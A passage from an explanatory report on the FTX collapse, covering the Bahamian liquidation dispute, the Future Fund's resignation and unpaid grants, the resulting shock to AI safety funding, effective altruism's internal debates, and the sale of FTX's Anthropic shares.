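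Sullivan & Cromwell had advised West Realm Shires when it bought LedgerX in 2021 for about $300 million. The bankrupt companies sold LedgerX in 2023 for about $50 million, which suggests that West Realm Shires had overpaid. Cleary faulted the law firm for drafting a clawback complaint against LedgerX's former owners when it should have given the investigation to Quinn Emanuel, which had no part in the original deal. He was unsure whether this had cost creditors anything, because the 2023 buyer had insisted on acquiring many of the same claims.

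He also asked for further investigation of the firm's work for Bankman-Fried on a purchase of shares in Robinhood, a trading app. After that investigation, Cleary reported that the firm had not ignored "red flags", according to The Block's *Examiner finds Sullivan & Cromwell didn't ignore 'red flags'* (2024).

### A second insolvency in Nassau

The Bahamian case began before the American one. On 10 November the Securities Commission of The Bahamas froze the assets of FTX Digital Markets, a local subsidiary of FTX Trading Ltd., and suspended its registration. At the Commission's request, the Bahamian Supreme Court appointed Brian Simms, a senior Bahamian lawyer, as provisional liquidator. According to Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Of The Bahamas Freezes Assets Of FTX* (2022), the company's directors lost their powers and nobody could move its assets without Simms's written approval.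 Two PwC accountants, Kevin Cambridge and Peter Greaves, joined him on 14 November, according to the Commission's *Securities Commission Update on FTX* (2022).

FTX Digital Markets never entered Chapter 11. Ray described it as a service provider that employed staff in the Bahamas, while the Commission regarded it as a licensed exchange business with customers and creditors to protect. If Ray was right, the liquidators controlled little more than an office and some bank accounts, but if FTX.com's customers had become customers of the Bahamian company, they could claim much of what the American debtors were trying to collect.

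The first dispute was over withdrawals. FTX reopened them for Bahamian users on 10 November and said that local regulators required it. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas denied this two days later in *Securities Commission Addresses FTX Statement on Bahamian Withdrawals* (2022) and warned that a liquidator might claw the money back. Some foreign customers had got around the freeze by buying NFTs, unique digital collectibles, at inflated prices from Bahamian users, who then withdrew the proceeds.

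### The transfers of 12 November

On 12 November, the day after the Chapter 11 filing, the Commission obtained a court order allowing it to move FTX's digital assets into wallets it controlled. Christina Rolle, the Commission's executive director, said in an affidavit that Bankman-Fried and Wang helped to make the transfers, according to the Bahamas Chronicle's *SCB Has $3.5 Billion of FTX Assets*.

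The liquidators' American lawyers spoke to the debtors' lawyers on 15 November about working together. The same day, the liquidators filed a Chapter 15 petition in New York that their lawyers had not mentioned on the call. On 17 November the debtors asked the Delaware court to take over the case. FTX Trading Ltd.'s *Emergency Motion Pursuant to Fed R. Bankr. P. 1014(b)* (2022) argued that two American courts might otherwise reach conflicting decisions about one group of companies.

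In the motion, the debtors also accused the Bahamian government of directing "unauthorized access" to their systems after the filing, in breach of the automatic stay. As evidence, they cited messages in which Bankman-Fried and Wang wrote that Bahamian regulators had told them to transfer the assets. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas (2022) confirmed the same day that it had directed the transfer, so the dispute was over its right to do so. The Commission relied on the Bahamian court order and on its understanding that FTX Digital Markets was not part of the American case, while the debtors maintained that the tokens were theirs.

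CoinDesk's *Bahamas FTX Liquidators Agree to Transfer Bankruptcy Case to Delaware* (2022) reported that the liquidators had agreed to move their petition to Delaware by the first hearing on 22 November. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas replied more fully to the accusation on 23 November. Its *Securities Commission Statement on Transfer Motion* (2022) called the allegations "intemperate and inaccurate" and objected that the debtors were relying on people they had themselves described as unreliable. It also argued that the thefts from FTX proved the need to secure the tokens quickly.

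This is a reasonable defence of the Commission's haste, because several hundred million dollars were stolen that weekend. Bankman-Fried seems to have had another motive for helping. Wang testified that Bankman-Fried preferred to send the assets to the Bahamian authorities because they "seemed friendly" and willing to let him keep control of the company. Miller had warned that Bankman-Fried could not transfer property belonging to the bankruptcy estate. Bankman-Fried's lawyers argued that he had obeyed a foreign government with physical power over him, but the trial judge treated the transfers as fraud during a bankruptcy when he calculated the sentence.

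Wang's testimony does not prove that the regulators, who had already removed the directors of FTX Digital Markets, shared Bankman-Fried's aim. But the debtors' investigators later found that FTX had paid a $1 million "bonus" to a former Bahamian official who helped it obtain its licence, and had given $675,000 to organisations connected to officials' families. Cleary does not link these payments to the transfers of 12 November.

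### $3.5 billion or $296 million

On 29 December the Securities Commission of The Bahamas (2022) valued the tokens it had taken at more than $3.5 billion, based on market prices when it took them. The debtors disputed this the next day, saying that the tokens were mostly FTT and had been worth about $296 million in total on 12 November. If they were right about what the tokens were, the higher figure is hard to believe, because it exceeds the value of all the FTT on the market just before the crash. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas (2023) replied that the debtors had incomplete information and had not asked the liquidators for more, but it did not list the tokens.

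The two sides also disagreed about whether the Commission had created new FTT. Ray had reported in November that an unauthorised source had "minted" about $300 million of it after the filing, and in December he attributed this to Bahamian instructions. The Commission replied that some tokens can be transferred only by destroying the old ones and issuing replacements, and that the process had not increased the total supply. This would explain why Ray's team saw new tokens appear, though it leaves open who owned them.

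### The settlement

In January 2023 the debtors and the liquidators agreed to cooperate and share information, and the Delaware court then recognised the Bahamian case under Chapter 15. Within months the two sides were again disputing who owned the assets. The liquidators wanted the Bahamian court to rule on whether "billions of dollars in assets" belonged to FTX Digital Markets. According to Reorg, a bankruptcy news service, the debtors called its estate "virtually empty" and accused the liquidators of trying to fill it with the debtors' property. In June the debtors told the Delaware judge that he should decide the matter (Sullivan, 2023, *FTX Challenges Bahamian Court Jurisdiction In Ch. 11*).

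In December 2023 the American and Bahamian sides agreed to pool their assets and let FTX.com customers claim in either country, which meant that neither court had to choose between them. Claims would be valued the same way in both countries and paid at about the same time, so it no longer made a financial difference to customers which company had legally held their accounts. The Bahamian company still has its own liquidators, who reported to the court in Nassau as recently as December 2025. The company and the trust that now manages the American estate are also suing Binance together.

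## The Future Fund's resignation and the shock to AI safety: letters, grant records and surveys

On 10 November 2022, hours before Bankman-Fried gave up control of FTX, the five people running the Future Fund resigned. Their letter, the fund's grant list and the forum threads that followed show what people were willing to write publicly that week. They are weaker evidence of what anyone knew privately, and the grant list did not record which grants FTX had paid.

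### Money promised and money paid

The FTX Future Fund planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and said it could in principle give up to $1 billion (*Announcing the Future Fund*, 2022). Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, with large contributions from Ellison, Wang and Singh. By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and by 1 September it had committed about $160 million.

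The fund grew so quickly partly because it let other people choose many of the grants. More than 100 "regrantors" had budgets between $100,000 and a few million dollars each, and the staff typically reviewed their proposals within 72 hours. By June, regrantors had chosen 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants, which accounted for $11 million of the $20 million granted for AI. Across all subjects, about two-thirds of their grants were for less than $50,000, so many recipients were probably individuals or small projects with little money in reserve.

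*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that the Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. Open Philanthropy, which is probably the field's largest funder and gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave about $46 million in 2023. The same overview puts the yearly cost of the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture at about $32 million ($19 million to $54 million). These figures cover different periods, but the Future Fund had become one of the field's main funders within six months.

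*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, citing the New York Times, reported that FTX had given or promised a much larger sum, more than $530 million, to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of this, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic shares, and only about $30 million was support for AI safety of the kind the Future Fund gave.

Some grants on the fund's website never went ahead. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reported that the trustees of Our World in Data, a research website, had turned down their grant. The American research organisation MITRE did not proceed with its grant either, according to FA Magazine's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. A $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, was on the website's list on 31 August and later disappeared without explanation.

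An anonymous source told FA Magazine that FTX would never pay about $90 million of what the fund had promised. If that figure and the $160 million cover the same grants, recipients had received about $70 million. This is a rough estimate, because the fund may have promised more after 1 September.

### The resignation letter

Nick Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, signed the resignation letter with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who had helped found effective altruism. They said they were resigning because they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that paid for the grants.

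The signatories condemned deception and dishonesty "in the strongest possible terms", but only "to the extent that" FTX's leaders had engaged in it. The condition was reasonable on 10 November. Customers could not withdraw their money, but nobody had yet been charged, and the signatories wrote that they were following events through the news. Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, by its co-chief executive Holden Karnofsky, was also cautious at first. On 13 November he added that FTX had "very likely" committed "outrageous, unacceptable fraud".

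For grantees, the most important news in the letter was that the fund would probably not honour many of its commitments. The signatories offered to answer questions in their personal capacities, but they had no money to give. Reynolds (2022) reported the resignation the next morning, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*.

### Unpaid grants and possible clawbacks

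Grantees still waiting for money could at best file a claim in the bankruptcy and wait with FTX's other creditors. Those that had already received money faced a possible clawback, because federal bankruptcy law can apply to gifts made up to two years before the filing. The Future Fund was less than nine months old, so every grant it had paid fell within that period.

The 90-day limit covers payments to creditors, not gifts, so *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* is wrong to treat mainly donations made after 11 August 2022 as having to be returned.

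Suppose the fund has promised a small research group $600,000 and paid $200,000 of it. The group has spent $140,000 of that money and has another $200,000 from other donors, so it holds $260,000. It spends $40,000 a month. If it ignores the risk of a clawback, it can operate for six and a half months while it tries to replace the missing $400,000. If it sets aside the full $200,000 in case FTX's creditors ask for it, it has $60,000 left, enough for six weeks. Long before any court ruled on the money, the group would have to decide whether to lay people off.

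Some grantees also thought they should return the money whether or not the law required it. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) summarised a Reuters report on academics who had lost promised funds and others who were trying to repay grants before anyone ordered them to. The payments news site PYMNTS (2023) named one academic who lost funding, Korbinian Kettnaker, who had to leave a PhD programme.

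Longterm Wiki's *EA Institutions' Response to the FTX Collapse* reports that the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, returned $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It also reports that the FTX estate investigated $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received between May and September 2022. The wiki's own checkers did not find support for either account in the source they tested, so the details are uncertain.

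In December 2023, Effective Ventures, which housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million, the largest settlement within the movement. The sum equalled everything Effective Ventures had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

### Emergency help and a higher bar for grants

Help began to appear within days. Nonlinear, a small AI safety funder, announced emergency funding on 13 November, and on 21 November a job-matching service opened for people who had lost Future Fund grants. Open Philanthropy, which had the most money to offer, published *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, which invited applications from people whose grants had not arrived and from people who wanted to set money aside for FTX's creditors. Applicants had to work on AI risk, pandemics or building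 the effective altruism community.

A reader asked whether Open Philanthropy could instead promise to cover any clawbacks, which might cost less than replacing every grant. Its staff did not expect to offer this. Another commenter explained that such a promise could make lawsuits more likely, because an estate has little reason to sue a student who cannot pay, but much more reason if a wealthy foundation has agreed to cover the bill.

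Open Philanthropy later recorded a total of $753,162 to help affected people change careers. Under the same programme, it gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise. Its records list grants to other organisations separately, so these sums are only part of its rescue spending.

Open Philanthropy did not promise to replace the Future Fund's grants, and it paused most new commitments in the same fields. Karnofsky expected many more applicants for a limited budget, so he wanted to raise the standard for grants. FTX's collapse was only part of the reason. Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that its available assets had lost almost half their value during 2022, mostly before FTX failed. Open Philanthropy still recommended more than $650 million in grants across all its causes that year, the most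 in its history.

To set the new standard, Open Philanthropy's staff ranked nearly all the long-term grants of the previous 18 months, together with some from FTX's funders, and worked out how far down the list their budget could go. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (January 2023), Karnofsky reported that about 40% of the organisation's own past spending would clearly qualify and another 30% would qualify under certain conditions. His best estimate was 55% overall. He added that this did not make the other grants bad, and he expected total spending to stay level or rise. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, also raised its standard. According to its *April 2023* (2023), 28% of its earlier 2022 grants would have failed the new one.

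The funding shortage was severe for people applying for grants that winter, but it does not seem to have shrunk the field permanently. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) at first described a steady decline in effective altruism grants after 2022, but withdrew that conclusion after adding donors missed in the first count. AI safety funding had recovered by 2024, when *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates it at about $111 million, though the field depended on Open Philanthropy for more than half of that, about $64 million.

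### The 2018 split at Alameda

The resignation letter drew hundreds of replies on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Many concerned an earlier crisis in 2018, when much of Alameda's senior staff left at once, a few months after the firm opened. Kerry Vaughan, a former manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote that the staff had objected to reckless trading, poor control of money and a failure to separate investors' funds from Alameda's own. Vaughan also alleged that Bankman-Fried had registered the company in his sole name after agreeing to share ownership, and that the movement's leaders had known about the dispute.

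Former employees agreed with only some of this. One accepted that staff were unhappy with Bankman-Fried's leadership but saw "no elaborate conspiracy", and denied that the severance agreements had banned criticism of the company. Another, who posted as nbouscal and was one of Vaughan's sources, had believed there was such a ban but had never signed an agreement, and conceded that the clause might have been removed. nbouscal stood by the core of the story about the ownership dispute, that senior staff had offered to buy Bankman-Fried out and he had instead used his sole legal ownership to buy them out.

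nbouscal also corrected the popular account of how Bankman-Fried made his first fortune. Alameda never managed to profit from the high price of bitcoin in South Korea in the way he had hoped, because the country's controls on moving money worked. It made perhaps $10 million to $30 million from the similar gap in Japan, then lost nearly all of it through bad trades and mismanagement before the staff left.

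It is harder to establish how much of this reached the movement's leaders. nbouscal had told a handful of people that Bankman-Fried belonged in jail, but thought they had taken it as exaggeration. nbouscal had heard only second-hand that others had spoken to leaders. One commenter was "confident" that Beckstead and MacAskill had known of the broken agreement, and another asked why. Someone who had made enquiries in 2021 had heard about a "hard breakup" but nothing about poor financial controls. A commenter from Lightcone, an organisation that had taken Future Fund money, said almost everyone they consulted had told them to assume that Bankman-Fried lied more than most people, but nobody had expected large-scale fraud.

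People seem to have kept these warnings private out of fear. The Lightcone commenter recalled that people asked for confidentiality because they thought Bankman-Fried was vindictive. Another person who had distrusted him early on asked what anyone should have done with "vague suspicions" and no evidence of a crime. Publishing the suspicions might have been defamatory, and the authorities would have had nothing to investigate.

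Commenters also disagreed about how much recipients should have checked. One argued that society could not function if every charity had to investigate its donors' moral character. Another replied that recipients should check more carefully the more they depend on a donor, so someone who relies on a single donor for two years' income should check much more than someone who deals with hundreds of people a week. Recipients could investigate a donor and decline the money, as MITRE and Our World in Data did, although neither has explained its concerns.

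In March 2023 Time magazine reported that several effective altruism leaders, including MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky, had heard concerns about Bankman-Fried by 2019. The former Alameda staff it interviewed had not foreseen fraud on the scale prosecutors alleged. The day after resigning, MacAskill had written on Twitter that if the movement's goodwill had "laundered fraud", he was ashamed. He later said he had not known of the fraud.

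Effective Ventures, where MacAskill and Beckstead had both been trustees, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. In December 2023, the charity announced that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone there knew of the crimes, but it did not publish the full findings. The reported finding answers the most serious accusation. The former employees' complaint was about dishonesty and bad controls at a trading firm in 2018, and leaders could have heard all of it without knowing that FTX would later take customers' money.

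### Whether the movement's ethics encouraged the fraud

Critics also blamed ideas that Bankman-Fried had learned from the movement. Many effective altruists are sympathetic to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. If only the total matters, a person may conclude that theft is acceptable when the money does enough good. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and rejected utilitarian justifications for rules against lying and stealing.

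Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk came from similar reasoning. A donor who cares only about expected value, the probability-weighted average result, should accept any bet with a positive average return. In a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he was willing to keep playing a game with a 51% chance of doubling everything and a 49% chance of losing it all. Each round multiplies the expected total by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected total is 22% higher, but the chance of having anything left is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about 0.1%.

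A forum commenter pointed out that this calculation assumes the worst outcome is zero. A business that fails with customers' money leaves victims and damages the cause it was meant to fund. Suppose losing the bet does as much harm as the original sum could have done good. The expected result of one round is then 0.51 × 2 − 0.49 × 1 = 0.53, far worse than keeping the original 1, so even a strict utilitarian should refuse the bet.

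Karnofsky's answer to whether a good cause could justify fraud was a flat "No". He described effective altruism as "being a good citizen, while ambitiously working toward a better world", and pointed to principles that the Centre for Effective Altruism had published before the collapse. Such statements show that the movement officially opposed fraud, but not how its members reasoned when large sums were at stake.

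Bankman-Fried may also have cared less about ethics than critics of utilitarianism assume. In messages that Vox published on 16 November 2022, he agreed that his talk of ethics had been mostly a front. nbouscal had suspected for years that Bankman-Fried wanted power more than he wanted to do good, but asked readers to give this guess very little weight. Utilitarian ideas probably made it easier for Bankman-Fried to justify risks and broken rules to himself and to colleagues such as Ellison, but it is much less clear that he would have behaved honestly without those ideas.

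### What members thought afterwards

In December 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism, both part of the effective altruism movement, surveyed effective altruists. They found that the crisis had lowered satisfaction with the movement by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale, though average sentiment was still about 7.5. Around half of respondents had new concerns about the movement's central organisations, its norms or its leaders, and more than 30% had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leadership.

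Members had therefore lost more confidence in the movement's leaders than in the movement itself. The survey probably understates the damage, because people who had already left in anger were less likely to answer. It also took place before the Time report and the trial, and one of its sponsors was among the organisations respondents were judging.

### FTX's shares in Anthropic

FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic in 2022 turned out very differently from the grants. Anthropic kept the money, and the shares, just under 8% of Anthropic by early 2024, stayed with Clifton Bay Investments, a bankrupt FTX subsidiary formerly called Alameda Research Ventures. The proceeds of any sale would therefore go to creditors.

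With the court's permission, the estate sold about two-thirds of its Anthropic shares in March 2024 for $884 million and the rest that summer for about $452 million. The total, roughly $1.34 billion, was more than two and a half times what FTX had paid and implied a value of about $17 billion for Anthropic. By September 2025 investors valued the company at $183 billion. New share issues would have reduced FTX's stake by then, but the creditors still missed out on many billions of dollars in gains because the estate sold early. Ray's team had to turn a risky private investment into cash for people who had been waiting since November 2022, and it could not have known how far the price would rise.
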